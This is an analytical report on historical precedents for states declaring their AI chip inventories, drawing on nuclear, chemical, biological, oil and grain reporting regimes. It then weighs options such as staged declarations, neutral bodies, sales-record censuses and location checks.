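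Chips are easier to account for than plutonium. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, can separate about eight tonnes a year. A 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. Chips can be counted one by one, so a careful count of a declared site should be exact.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) template for safeguards agreements protects the declaring state's information. The agency may not pass what it learns to any other state, except for specific information that its Board of Governors needs. It can publish summaries only if the states concerned agree. A state can also ask inspectors to read sensitive design documents on its own premises instead of sending copies to the agency. The MIRI draft agreement, by contrast, would give the United States and China every compute register in full.

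A state can take nuclear material out of safeguards for military uses that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows, such as fuelling a submarine, but only for as long as the material is in that use. It must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency the quantity and composition of the material, but need not reveal anything classified about the activity. A chip register could similarly record how many chips a secret data centre holds but not what they are used for. Some governments might still find the count too revealing.

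The states that already had nuclear weapons accepted much weaker obligations than those without them. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to inspections that would apply only to states without nuclear weapons, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. The United States responded by offering to open its own civil facilities to inspection, and signed an agreement to do so in 1977. Under Britain's current agreement, published by the UK government (2018), Britain likewise gives the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of civil facilities but can exclude material for national security reasons.

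None of the five NPT-recognised nuclear powers has put all its nuclear material under safeguards. A compute agreement would have to place the heaviest obligations on two of them, the United States and China, because they own most of the chips. Nuclear safeguards are therefore a better precedent for a declaration by Malaysia than for one by the United States or China.

### North Korea's missing plutonium

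North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer, 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). Its initial report, sent on 4 May, revealed more than outsiders had expected, including two large reactors under construction and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a reprocessing plant. The foreign minister told an American delegation that inspectors could see anything they liked, even facilities missing from the inventory (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

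The North Koreans also showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it was all they had ever separated, in one operation in 1990. The inspectors tested this claim by sampling the plutonium and the waste. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the proportion of americium in a sample indicates when someone separated the plutonium. The analyses pointed to several operations, and the plutonium did not match the waste. North Korea must have separated more than it declared, but nobody could tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

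Mistakes in states' reports to the IAEA are common, and states usually resolve them when asked. North Korea resolved some minor ones. The large ones drew attention to two sites that American satellites had photographed but North Korea had not listed. Both looked like nuclear waste stores, and trees had been planted to disguise them. Inspectors briefly visited one in September 1992 and saw a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level.

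North Korea refused to let inspectors back. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. The agency replied that military sites were not exempt, and in February 1993 it demanded a special inspection. In March, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. North Korea (1995) later called the inconsistencies the agency had found "a deliberate fabrication by the IAEA secretariat".

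The inspectors had noticed the first inconsistencies within about two months of North Korea's declaration, but they could not force it to let them into the two sites. In 1994 the United States made a deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production and delayed access to the sites for at least five years. Fischer thinks Washington decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, as long as it made no more. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

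The IAEA found evidence of undeclared plutonium by examining the plutonium that had been declared. Chip inspectors could not do the same, because examining 10,000 declared chips would not show whether another 10,000 were in a different building. They would have to rely on sales and production records, satellites or informants.

### Iraq and South Africa

For years, inspectors visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found Iraq's declared fuel in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in buildings the inspectors did not visit. Inspectors found the uranium enrichment equipment only after the Gulf War of 1991, when they had much wider powers. The IAEA later acknowledged that safeguards at the time had concentrated on what a state declared.

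The International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a model Additional Protocol in May 1997 in response to the cases of Iraq and North Korea. According to the NRC (1997), the American nuclear regulator, it was then the latest in a series of decisions since 1991 that widened what states report and where inspectors can go. A state that accepts the protocol also declares uranium mines, factories for centrifuge parts, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can usually ask for access on 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states have accepted the protocol. South Korea disclosed in 2004, a few months after its protocol took effect, that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers.

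*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to assess states' reports and plan its visits. Wasil, Reed and colleagues propose similar checks for AI in the paper but expect states to find ways around them, for example by putting a data centre inside a power plant, where its electricity use would not stand out. A compute agreement modelled on the Additional Protocol would require states to declare chip factories and server imports as well as chips, so that inspectors could look for discrepancies between the declarations.

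In South Africa, inspectors were able to check a declaration that covered years of secret production. The country had built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the NPT in July 1991. Its initial report that October listed its highly enriched uranium but did not mention that much of it had come from bombs. Inspectors used the enrichment plant's old operating records to calculate how much it could have produced, and at first the result did not match the declared stock. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs, and South Africa opened the former weapons sites and their records. The IAEA then concluded that it had no reason to think the inventory was incomplete.

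This took about two years, with a government that had given up its bombs and wanted to be believed. It also helped that a single plant had made all the weapons-grade uranium and kept daily records. TSMC's and Nvidia's records could similarly help reconstruct a chip inventory, but only up to the point where chips pass to resellers and smugglers.

### Plutonium totals and China's silence

The nearest nuclear precedent for exchanging only national totals of chips is a set of guidelines from December 1997, in which nine states, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan, promised to publish their stocks of civil plutonium each year. The text appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1998). The governments announced the guidelines as national policy in diplomatic notes, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty. Each state reports totals for each stage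 of processing, rounded to 100 kilograms, and does not have to list sites. The guidelines have no provision for checking the totals.

The form for declaring civilian plutonium has separate lines for foreign-owned plutonium in a country and for plutonium the country keeps abroad. At the end of 2024, Japan owned 44.4 tonnes but had 8.6 tonnes at home, with the rest in Britain and France, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Chips can also be held outside their owner's country, and a register with the same two lines could show Chinese-owned chips in Malaysia without counting them twice. It would not show chips that Chinese companies rent.

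China's last report gave its stock as 40.9 kilograms at the end of 2016. By 2 March 2026, China had not submitted any of the eight reports for 2017 to 2024. The United States also skipped its report for 2023 but submitted one for 2024. Neither country broke a treaty by failing to report.

China stopped reporting while it was developing reprocessing plants and advanced reactors that could produce far more plutonium. In 2021 Hui Zhang of Harvard University urged it to resume timely reports to ease fears that it would divert plutonium to weapons. There was no evidence that China intended to do so, according to Indian Defence News' *China Nuclear Reprocessing To Create Stockpiles Of Weapons-Level Materials* (2021). The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, also cites the missing reports in its analysis of China's nuclear build-up.

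China has used Japan's published plutonium figures against it. In April 2026 China's foreign ministry issued a working paper that cited the 44.4 tonnes of plutonium to help argue that Japan was close to being able to build nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *China releases Working Paper on the Issue of Japan’s Nuclear Armament*. In August China's ambassador to Russia wrote that the stock was enough for about 5,500 warheads, according to TASS's *Japan has enough plutonium to make 5.500 nuclear warheads*. That works out to about eight kilograms per warhead and includes the four-fifths of the stock that Japan keeps in Europe. By October a Chinese arms control association was citing Japan's figures for the end of 2025, according to 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*.

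Japan has kept publishing anyway, in more detail than the guidelines require. But a government considering announcing its chip total can see that a rival may quote the number for years without publishing its own.

### Chemical declarations and the firms that backed them

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons and set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check that members comply. A new member has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons, their exact locations, the plants that made them, and the relevant parts of its civilian chemical industry. It updates the industrial declaration every year.

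How much a company must report depends on the chemical. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War, but manufacturers now use it in large amounts to make plastics. The declaration covers sites that make more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and gives the output only as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Chemicals that are more useful as weapons have a much lower reporting threshold and require more exact figures.

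Other members can see these declarations, so rivals receive data about one another's industry. States mark how sensitive each item is, and the OPCW's staff and the other members must protect it accordingly. During an inspection, the company and the inspectors can agree to cover equipment or restrict access to a room. Companies worried about their secrets, but governments had consulted them while drafting these rules, and some companies had hosted trial inspections.

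The main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, lobbied the Senate to approve the convention. Its members did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. They also wanted to protect their exports, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. The association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports.

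Even with this support, the United States submitted its industrial declarations about three years late. Congress was slow to pass the act that bound American companies, and the government then had to write detailed regulations. It sent the declarations in 2000, and only then could inspections of ordinary American chemical plants begin, though other members had already been accepting inspections of their own plants. Congress also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. A US-China agreement on chips could face the same delay, and China would probably not keep sending its registers for three years while it waited for the American ones.

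### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had removed all of it by the following summer. But inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration, including traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had declared none. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to resolve these questions. Syria amended its declaration repeatedly, but 19 of the team's 26 questions were still open when President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. A few months later, the OPCW's head said that more than 100 further sites might have been involved.

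Syria's declaration led to the removal of 1,300 tonnes of material for chemical weapons while the country was at war, but it did not stop the government from using sarin again in 2017.

Some incomplete declarations are honest. Albania declared no chemical weapons when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, then found about 16 tonnes of mustard and other agents in an old bunker and declared them in 2003. Governments keep worse records than outsiders assume, and a large country's first chip register would probably need many corrections. Inspectors would have to judge whether each correction reflected an honest mistake, as Albania's did, or suggested deliberate concealment, as Syria's did.

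### The biological protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors would have visited a sample of the declared sites and investigated suspected breaches.

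In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and that inspectors' visits would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The American drug industry had opposed routine visits for years. A company's most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe, and an inspector could take enough of it on a swab to grow it elsewhere.

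The officials had more to protect than they admitted. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, including one in which the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The government considered the projects defensive and therefore legal, but an inspector might have disagreed, and the United States had left them out of its voluntary reports.

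Only those voluntary reports remain. Since 1987 members have promised to fill in yearly forms about their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease, but nobody checks the forms. For most of that time fewer than half the members sent them in, and participation rose to somewhat more than half only in the early 2020s. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China has submitted its data every year since 1988, a better record than it has on plutonium. Even a full set of forms can be false, and the Soviet Union filed some in the late 1980s while running the largest secret germ weapons programme in history.

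### Which of the two AI chips resemble

The two schemes fared differently for several reasons, and AI chips match the chemical case on some and the biological case on others:

| | Chemical convention | Biological protocol | Chip inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, in tonnes | Hardly, because microbes multiply | Yes |
| What could a visitor take away? | Some details of production | A strain that anyone can grow | Little, unless inspectors examine the software |
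| Secret government work at risk | Little, since the United States was already destroying its weapons | Biodefence research | Military and intelligence computing |
| Cost to American firms if the United States stays out | Lost exports | None | None at present |

Timing also mattered, because governments finished the chemical convention as the Cold War ended, while the biological draft reached a new administration that was sceptical of treaties in general. Two cases are too few to tell whether the draft would have survived under another president.

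As objects to count, chips are much closer to chemicals. Nobody can grow a data centre from a swab.

The software on the chips is more like a microbe, because a trained AI model is a file and anyone who copies it has the whole model. Counting chips therefore exposes companies to roughly the risks that chemical firms accepted, while checking what the chips are doing would raise the fears that drug companies had in 2001. Harack and colleagues similarly judge that AI agreements resembling older ones on technologies such as civil nuclear energy are about as verifiable as those were, and that rules about computations are the new problem.

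The politics of AI chips currently look more like those of biology than those of chemicals. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI chips and intend to keep using them, and American companies would lose nothing if their government refused to declare. The chemical convention restricts its members' trade in chemicals with countries that stay out. A similar ban on trade in chips would hurt American companies only if other countries were willing to stop buying from Nvidia.

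## Precedents in economic data: oil, grain and semiconductors

States also report their stocks of oil and grain to one another, mainly to keep prices steadier. Most of this reporting is voluntary, no inspectors check it, and it puts no limit on what anyone may own. An agreement to exchange chip counts without capping them would work in much the same way.

### Why oil producers and consumers share data

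The price of crude oil fell to about $10 a barrel at the end of 1998 and passed $30 in 2000. Energy ministers put part of the blame on poor statistics, according to JODI's *History*. Without reliable figures on oil stocks, producers can pump too much and buyers can panic over a shortage that doesn't exist. The organisations that set out to fix the statistics were less sure that poor data was to blame. IEA's *Energy Data -- Gathering Organisations Announce Further Steps to Transparency* mentions the criticism of the data but adds "whether justified or not".

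In 2001 six international organisations began a trial collection of oil data by sending governments a questionnaire that asked for 42 figures. The six included OPEC, whose members export oil, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which was founded after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 and whose members mostly import it. Within six months 55 countries were taking part, and after a year more than 70 were, accounting for 90% of the world's oil supply and demand. The trial became permanent and is now called the Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI). Since 2005 the secretariat of the International Energy Forum (IEF), which brings together energy ministers from exporting and importing countries, has coordinated it from Riyadh.

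By the 25th of each month, a national authority in each participating country fills in a spreadsheet for the Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI), covering the previous two months. The spreadsheet gives national totals for oil production, demand, imports, exports and end-of-month stocks, but not the locations of the tanks or the owners of the oil. Each country sends the spreadsheet to an organisation it already belongs to, so Saudi Arabia can report through OPEC and Japan through the IEA. These organisations may query a figure but may not change it, and JODI doesn't estimate missing figures. Anyone can download the results for free.

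In 2008, ministers called for similar data on natural gas, and the public database opened six years later. According to JODI, they also called for annual figures on production capacity and expansion plans, which would be the closest equivalent in oil to declaring data centres under construction.

### Gaps in the stock figures

JODI rates a country's data as complete if the country supplies more than 90% of the figures on production, demand and stock changes. By JODI's count, only 52 countries and territories, or 44% of participants, met this standard in the second half of 2025, down from 64 in early 2022. Saudi Arabia, the United States and India got good ratings for completeness, regularity and punctuality, while China and Russia got none. The United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Iran had sent nothing for a whole year, even before the war of 2026 disrupted the Gulf.

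Data on oil stocks is particularly weak. IEF's *Global Oil Inventories* (2024) notes that official stock data is often under-reported outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. IEF says JODI covers a smaller share of the world market than it did 20 years ago because demand has grown fastest outside the OECD. Some gaps are deliberate. The oil analyst Bob McNally named China and Russia among countries that don't measure some of their stocks "for security reasons".

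IEA members have much stricter duties. A 1974 agreement requires members that are net importers to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net oil imports. Many members let companies meet part of the obligation with "tickets", according to the IEA. The seller of a ticket reserves oil for the buyer for a fee, and the contract specifies the oil's quantity, quality and location. Governments have to keep track of these contracts, or two countries could count the same barrel.

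The agency publishes monthly figures for each OECD country's oil stocks, covering both industry and government-controlled oil. Members accept this because they have promised to help one another in an oil crisis. A member that secretly ran down its stocks would be relying on everyone else's reserves, so each has a reason to want the others' figures and to provide its own.

China isn't a full member of the International Energy Agency (IEA), and the agency has to estimate its oil stocks. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) estimated that Chinese crude stocks fell by 41 million barrels in June. The agency draws on various sources for countries outside the OECD, according to its *Documentation MODS*. Commercial firms also measure stocks from satellite images, which is possible because many crude tanks have floating roofs that sink as the oil drains out.

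### China's unpublished grain stocks

Food prices jumped in 2007–08 and again in 2010–11. In the first crisis, several countries restricted rice exports and importers rushed to buy, although there was no great shortage. The G20, a group of large economies that includes China, responded in 2011 by creating the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS), which collects figures on the supply, use and stocks of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) hosts its secretariat.

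China takes part in AMIS but keeps its grain stocks secret, so others have to estimate them. According to DTN's *China's Corn Glut* (2016), an official at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) said that the Chinese government forbids publication and that nobody outside the government knows the true figure. The USDA projected that China would have 110 million tonnes of maize in store at the end of the season, while others, including the Dutch bank Rabobank, put the stock at 250 million. The difference was roughly equal to the world's annual maize exports.

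Earlier estimates had been even further apart. In February 2001 FAO raised its figure for China's cereal stocks tenfold, which doubled its estimate for the entire world. The USDA was revising its own figure at about the same time and had to rely partly on remarks by Chinese officials and state media reports. According to the USDA, one official had mentioned 250 million tonnes in state reserves and at least 135 million on farms, and China Daily later reported a total of about 500 million. Between 1999 and 2003 world stocks appeared to fall by 220 million tonnes, with China accounting for almost 80% of the fall. Analysts worried about a coming shortage, although most of the decline was in their own estimates of China's stocks.

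In 2003 China's State Grain Administration asked the country's main planning commission for permission to publish regular reports on grain stocks. It was still waiting for approval when Dow Jones Newswires wrote about the request, in a story that the Malaysian Palm Oil Board reposted. A senior USDA official argued at the time that China would do better to release its own figures than to leave the market to foreign analysts.

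Schwoob's *The political dimension of agricultural markets information* examines why China still withheld information after AMIS began. Officials wanted to avoid turmoil within the administration, and there was a political consensus that growing enough food at home is a matter of national security. Companies also didn't want to give away market information they had gathered themselves. None of these reasons depends on grain having a military use, and all three would also apply to AI chips, which do have military uses.

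### The American chip questionnaire of 2021

During the pandemic, carmakers had to stop production lines because they couldn't get enough chips. In September 2021 the US Commerce Department tried to find out where the bottlenecks were. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) invited chipmakers and their customers around the world to answer a questionnaire by 8 November. The department asked chipmakers for their sales figures, inventories, largest customers and each customer's share of sales, according to Daum's *Chipmakers balk at U.S. survey arguing information is secret*.

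Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned of "other tools in our tool box" if companies refused (KED Global, *Semiconductor shortages*). One of those tools was the Defense Production Act (The Japan Times, 2021), which the Biden administration later used to survey AI developers. A department spokesperson said the department would decide whether to compel answers based on the number and quality of those it received.

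Lawmakers and executives in Taiwan and South Korea objected to the Biden administration's request for supply chain data, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Neither Samsung nor TSMC publishes a list of its customers. Ashley Feng of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Northam (2021) that the questions also covered research and manufacturing processes, many of which could count as trade secrets. South Korea's finance ministry said the country's companies were negotiating with Washington about how much to disclose.

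According to Shen in *US demand for chip supply data from TSMC, Samsung, Apple, others*, people in the Chinese industry worried instead that the answers would help the United States choose targets for sanctions. TSMC had already stopped supplying some Chinese companies because of American sanctions, and its customer list would have shown which ones it still served.

On the day of the deadline, Raimondo told Shepardson (2021) that the chief executives had all promised her "robust and complete data flows". TSMC gave no information about individual customers. Samsung also withheld it, citing its contracts, and said it had consulted the department first (BNN Bloomberg). SK Hynix, the other big Korean chipmaker, also submitted its data after talks with the department and said it had respected its clients' trust. The department accepted the incomplete answers and didn't use the Defense Production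 Act.

The U.S. Department of Commerce published its findings in January 2022, based on more than 150 responses. Buyers' median demand for chips was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, and their median inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. These figures showed how exposed manufacturers were to further disruption and didn't reveal any one company's position. But they couldn't show whether a particular shipment had gone to a sanctioned buyer, because that requires customers' names.

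The companies feared more requests would follow. In KED Global's *US survey findings on chip shortage rattle global chipmakers*, an industry official said that foreign chipmakers with factories in the United States would have no choice but to answer, even if the information was sensitive. The 2021 request suggests that this was too pessimistic, at least for companies as hard to replace as TSMC.

### The OECD's map of cloud computing

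The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* found that no country had data on its own AI compute capacity. The OECD then worked with researchers from Oxford University Innovation on a way to measure part of that capacity from public information. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* describes the method.

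Cloud companies advertise which chips customers can rent in each "cloud region", an area with one or more groups of data centres. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* counts these regions by country and records the types of chip on offer. A 2023 pilot found that six large providers had 187 regions in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD countries had cloud chips suitable for training advanced models, and four more had chips suitable only for running them.

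The current version divides regions into smaller zones and automatically queries the systems of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and the Swiss firm Exoscale. Each zone's rating depends on the best chip it offers, so a single H100 puts it in the top tier. The OECD acknowledges that the cloud companies don't disclose how many chips they have.

If one of these seven providers ran the port city site in Arvenia, the invented country from earlier examples, the OECD would record one top-tier zone whether the site had 40 H100s or 40,000. The telecoms company's 25,000 Ascends would be missing, because the method doesn't yet cover Huawei's cloud or classify its chips. The university's cluster would be missing too, since the public can't rent it. The OECD hopes to add estimates of energy use and data centre capacity, which would better indicate scale.

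### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, might be a natural place to start sharing chip counts, because its members are friendly and some of them make or host many chips. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and it had 26 signatories by November 2026. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* describes the partnership as a non-binding political declaration.

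The Pax Silica declaration does not commit its members to report chips or computing capacity. They promise to cooperate on investment security and on enforcing their own rules to protect sensitive technology. The San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), does not require such reporting either. It defines what the members want to protect. The State Department proposed five working groups to follow it up, and the one on cooperation across the AI supply chain could eventually take up data sharing.

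Two other plans come slightly closer. The members will draw up a list of critical technologies, and Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told the Financial Times that the agreement would help them share information about where supply chains need to be more diverse, according to UDN's *美國及盟友簽署舊金山宣言 聯手強化AI供應鏈防堵中國*. But the list won't show how much of each technology a country has. Helberg also announced a "Pax Pass" for valuable AI goods that members ship through Panama, with faster processing and checks on the cargo (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)). This could produce records of chips in transit along that route, but not of chips already installed.

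Even these friendly states have not agreed to exchange chip counts, so fear of giving targets to a rival can't be the only reason governments withhold them. The United States can rely on its export conditions instead, and its partners haven't publicly asked for US counts in return.

### Why market data is not enough for rivals

JODI asked governments for little sensitive information, since national totals don't reveal which sites to attack or who a company's customers are. It also let exporters share data without reporting to the IEA, which importing countries had set up partly to protect themselves from those exporters. Pax Silica couldn't serve as a similarly neutral body for the United States and China. When a reporter asked about the San Francisco Declaration, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA.

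Above all, both exporters and importers expected to gain from steadier prices. The chipmakers of 2021 had less to gain from answering, because the shortage hurt their customers far more than it hurt them. With AI chips, the side that is ahead may see no gain in sharing data.

AMIS had the same advantages as JODI: national totals, a neutral secretariat and a shared interest in calm markets. These were not enough to get China to disclose its grain stocks, which it regarded as a security matter. Both the United States and China already think of AI chips that way.

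Voluntary figures are also hard to rely on for checking compliance. OPEC members report their own oil production, but OPEC uses estimates from outside sources to judge whether they have kept to their quotas. A member that is pumping too much has a reason to report less. A state that had agreed to limit its AI chips would have the same reason to undercount them.

Grain traders can work around missing data from one country, but military planners can't. The USDA publishes world grain totals that leave China out, which are useful because China exports little of its reserve. An American estimate of the world's compute without China would omit the country that the US government most wants to know about. If China had twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the world total would be only about 10% higher, a tolerable error for someone forecasting electricity demand. But the United States would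 have less than four times as much compute as China, rather than about seven times as much.

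## Ways to make a declaration less costly to give

Several proposals would let a state declare its chips without showing a rival the full register. Some omit or delay the sensitive details, and others change who receives them. One would let the state hand over the full register in sealed form and open it one entry at a time.

### Totals before sites

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, worked through the same problem for nuclear warheads in 2005. The National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons* describes four levels of detail. Arvenia, the invented country from earlier examples, could declare its chips the same way:

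| Level | Nuclear weapons | Arvenia's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National total | 59,022 H100-equivalents |
| 2 | Totals by type and status | 40,016 H100s and 25,008 Ascend 910Cs |
| 3 | Number at each facility | Chips in the port city, the valley and the capital |
| 4 | Serial number, type, status and location of each weapon | 65,024 lines, one for each chip |

An attacker cannot learn where to strike from a national total. The National Academies found no persuasive security reason for the five recognised nuclear powers to keep their warhead totals secret. A total can still be informative, since American estimates of Russia's stock may have been too high or too low by as many as 5,000 warheads.

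But a total would still show that a country is short of chips, and investigators could use it to estimate how many were smuggled. It is also the easiest kind of declaration to fake, because it doesn't list any sites that inspectors could visit.

A government could publish its total AI compute without negotiating. This would be quick, but it would give up a bargaining chip if the other side published nothing, and the two governments might count different things. In 1991–92 the United States and Russia made informal pledges about their short-range nuclear weapons, with no detailed exchange of data. Some people later accused Russia of redeploying such weapons. Russia denied it, and the two countries had no agreed figures to settle the matter.

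### The largest sites first

States could also declare their biggest data centres first and the rest later. In their notes to Article V, Scher and colleagues suggest giving states ten days to declare and centralise sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. An appendix to the treaty sets a different timetable. States would declare clusters above 10,000 on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest within two years. Under the appendix, Arvenia would declare its sites in the port city and the valley, which hold 99.96% of its compute, on the first day. It could leave the university's 24 chips until the second year.

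A rival has probably already found a country's large sites, so declaring only those gives away the least. Scher and colleagues compare this approach to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

They also admit that a staged plan gives states more opportunity to hide chips. By their figures, a cluster of just under 1,000 H100s could reach the treaty's training limit in about 12 days, but a state would have until day 100 to register it. That delay matters much less if the agreement has no training limit.

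Scher and colleagues also outline a slower political sequence, which they call one possible path, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with limited declarations of the chips they track. They would then report to each other confidentially once a year on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the location and capacity of the data centres. Other countries could volunteer the number of their large data centres. Negotiations on limits would come only after that. This reverses the order of the US-Soviet exchanges, in which the two sides shared data to help check limits on each other's weapons.

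### A confidential exchange

Two states can agree to keep each other's data secret, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missile coordinates under START I. The National Academies thought confidential declarations could deliver most of the security benefits of openness. Terrorists, third countries and newspapers would not see the declared data. China has used Japan's published plutonium stocks against it, but could not openly do the same with a rival's confidential figures.

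Under the agreement, the whole declaration still goes to the rival, the reader governments fear most. Companies would also have to trust a foreign government not to share their inventories with its own firms.

Confidentiality and low detail together did not persuade Russia to exchange data on its nuclear stocks in the 1990s. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1994 to exchange data on their total stocks of warheads and nuclear material. In June 1995, the United States proposed a confidential exchange of current totals, along with yearly figures for warheads dismantled since 1980 and material produced since 1970. Russia declined to discuss the draft. The chairman of the American side had the impression that the draft asked for far more than some of the Russians were prepared to consider. The yearly figures may have been the problem, but Russia showed no interest in a new American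 draft in 2000 either.

### A neutral body

Governments could instead send their registers to an international body that tells members only whether each register appears correct. The IAEA already works roughly this way with nuclear material, and its staff face criminal penalties for leaks, according to Scher and colleagues.

A body like this would address the objection about targeting better than a confidential exchange would, as long as it kept its secrets. Every member would have to trust the body's staff and computer security, and a single break-in could expose every member's data centres. A small state might accept this more readily than the United States or China.

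The technical body in the MIRI draft would also have to protect state and commercial secrets, but it would pass everything to the US and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on checking the evidence themselves. If they do, a body that withheld the registers from them would be of little use to the two countries with the most chips.

### Counting from sales records

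Chip companies' sales records could replace part of a declaration. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a "census" of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records and any government registries. According to the paper, coverage should be very high with little effort, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips in a limited number of large data centres, and export rules already require these companies to keep records.

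This is plausible for the United States but much less so for China, where smuggled chips may be a large share of the total. In Arvenia, Nvidia's records would show 40,016 H100s, or 68% of the country's compute. Counting the rest would require Huawei's records.

Counting chips from sales records spares a government from compiling a register, and the records may name only the buyer, without showing which building holds the chips. But this method exposes customer lists and requires governments to trust the countries where the chip companies are based. If Washington counted other countries' chips from Nvidia's sales records and published no count of its own, Chinese analysts would have another example of one-way transparency.

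Customs data can help track chips traded between countries. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reports that researchers have used ordinary trade codes to identify the intermediary countries through which chips are routed to evade export controls.

### Location checks

A location check could show that a chip is in the declared country without an inspector visiting it. A server times how long the chip takes to return a signed message. No signal travels faster than light, so

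distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. Arvenia could use this method to show that its H100s had not gone abroad without disclosing their addresses. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

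Nvidia already offers software that checks a chip's location, but a government that wanted to cheat could attack it. MIRI's *Summary* of March 2026 repeats the warning that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's signing key and fake its location. The check also works only on chips that respond to it, so it could confirm the location of 40,000 declared chips without finding any undeclared ones.

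Ansari rates 20 ways of overseeing chips by how close they are to use. The ratings most relevant to a declaration, with published estimates of the time still needed, are:

| Method | Ansari's rating | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips | Ready | None |
| Analysis of trade data | Ready | None |
| Registry of individual chips | Near-term | No estimate |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Months for less secure versions |
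| Location checks that resist tampering | Needs research | Two to five years, plus time to install |
| Meters on the chip that count its computations | Needs research | 18 months to four years, plus four years to spread |

"Near-term" means the method needs engineering but no basic research. The estimates are not independent, because they all come from one 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues, which is used both by Ansari and by Scher and colleagues. Late in 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that report, so they did not shorten its estimate of two to five years. New chips with secure mechanisms might take another four years to become common. Scher and colleagues think existing chips could get these mechanisms in one or two years if someone is already tracking the chips.

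Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one design, a separate secure processor attached to existing chips, which they think engineers could develop and test in under two years. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around both built-in and attached devices until research has advanced substantially. Ansari argues that the devices need only reveal tampering reliably rather than prevent it, which is closer to the standard the IAEA applies.

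In the worst case, chips that can meter their own use would take eight years to develop and become widespread. Ansari warns that chip production may be spread across more companies by then, which would make the chips harder to impose. A declaration in the next few years would have to rely on records and inspectors instead.

### Sealed declarations

A state can use a cryptographic technique called a commitment to declare everything at once and reveal it gradually. The technique depends on a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the text or find two texts that give the same code.

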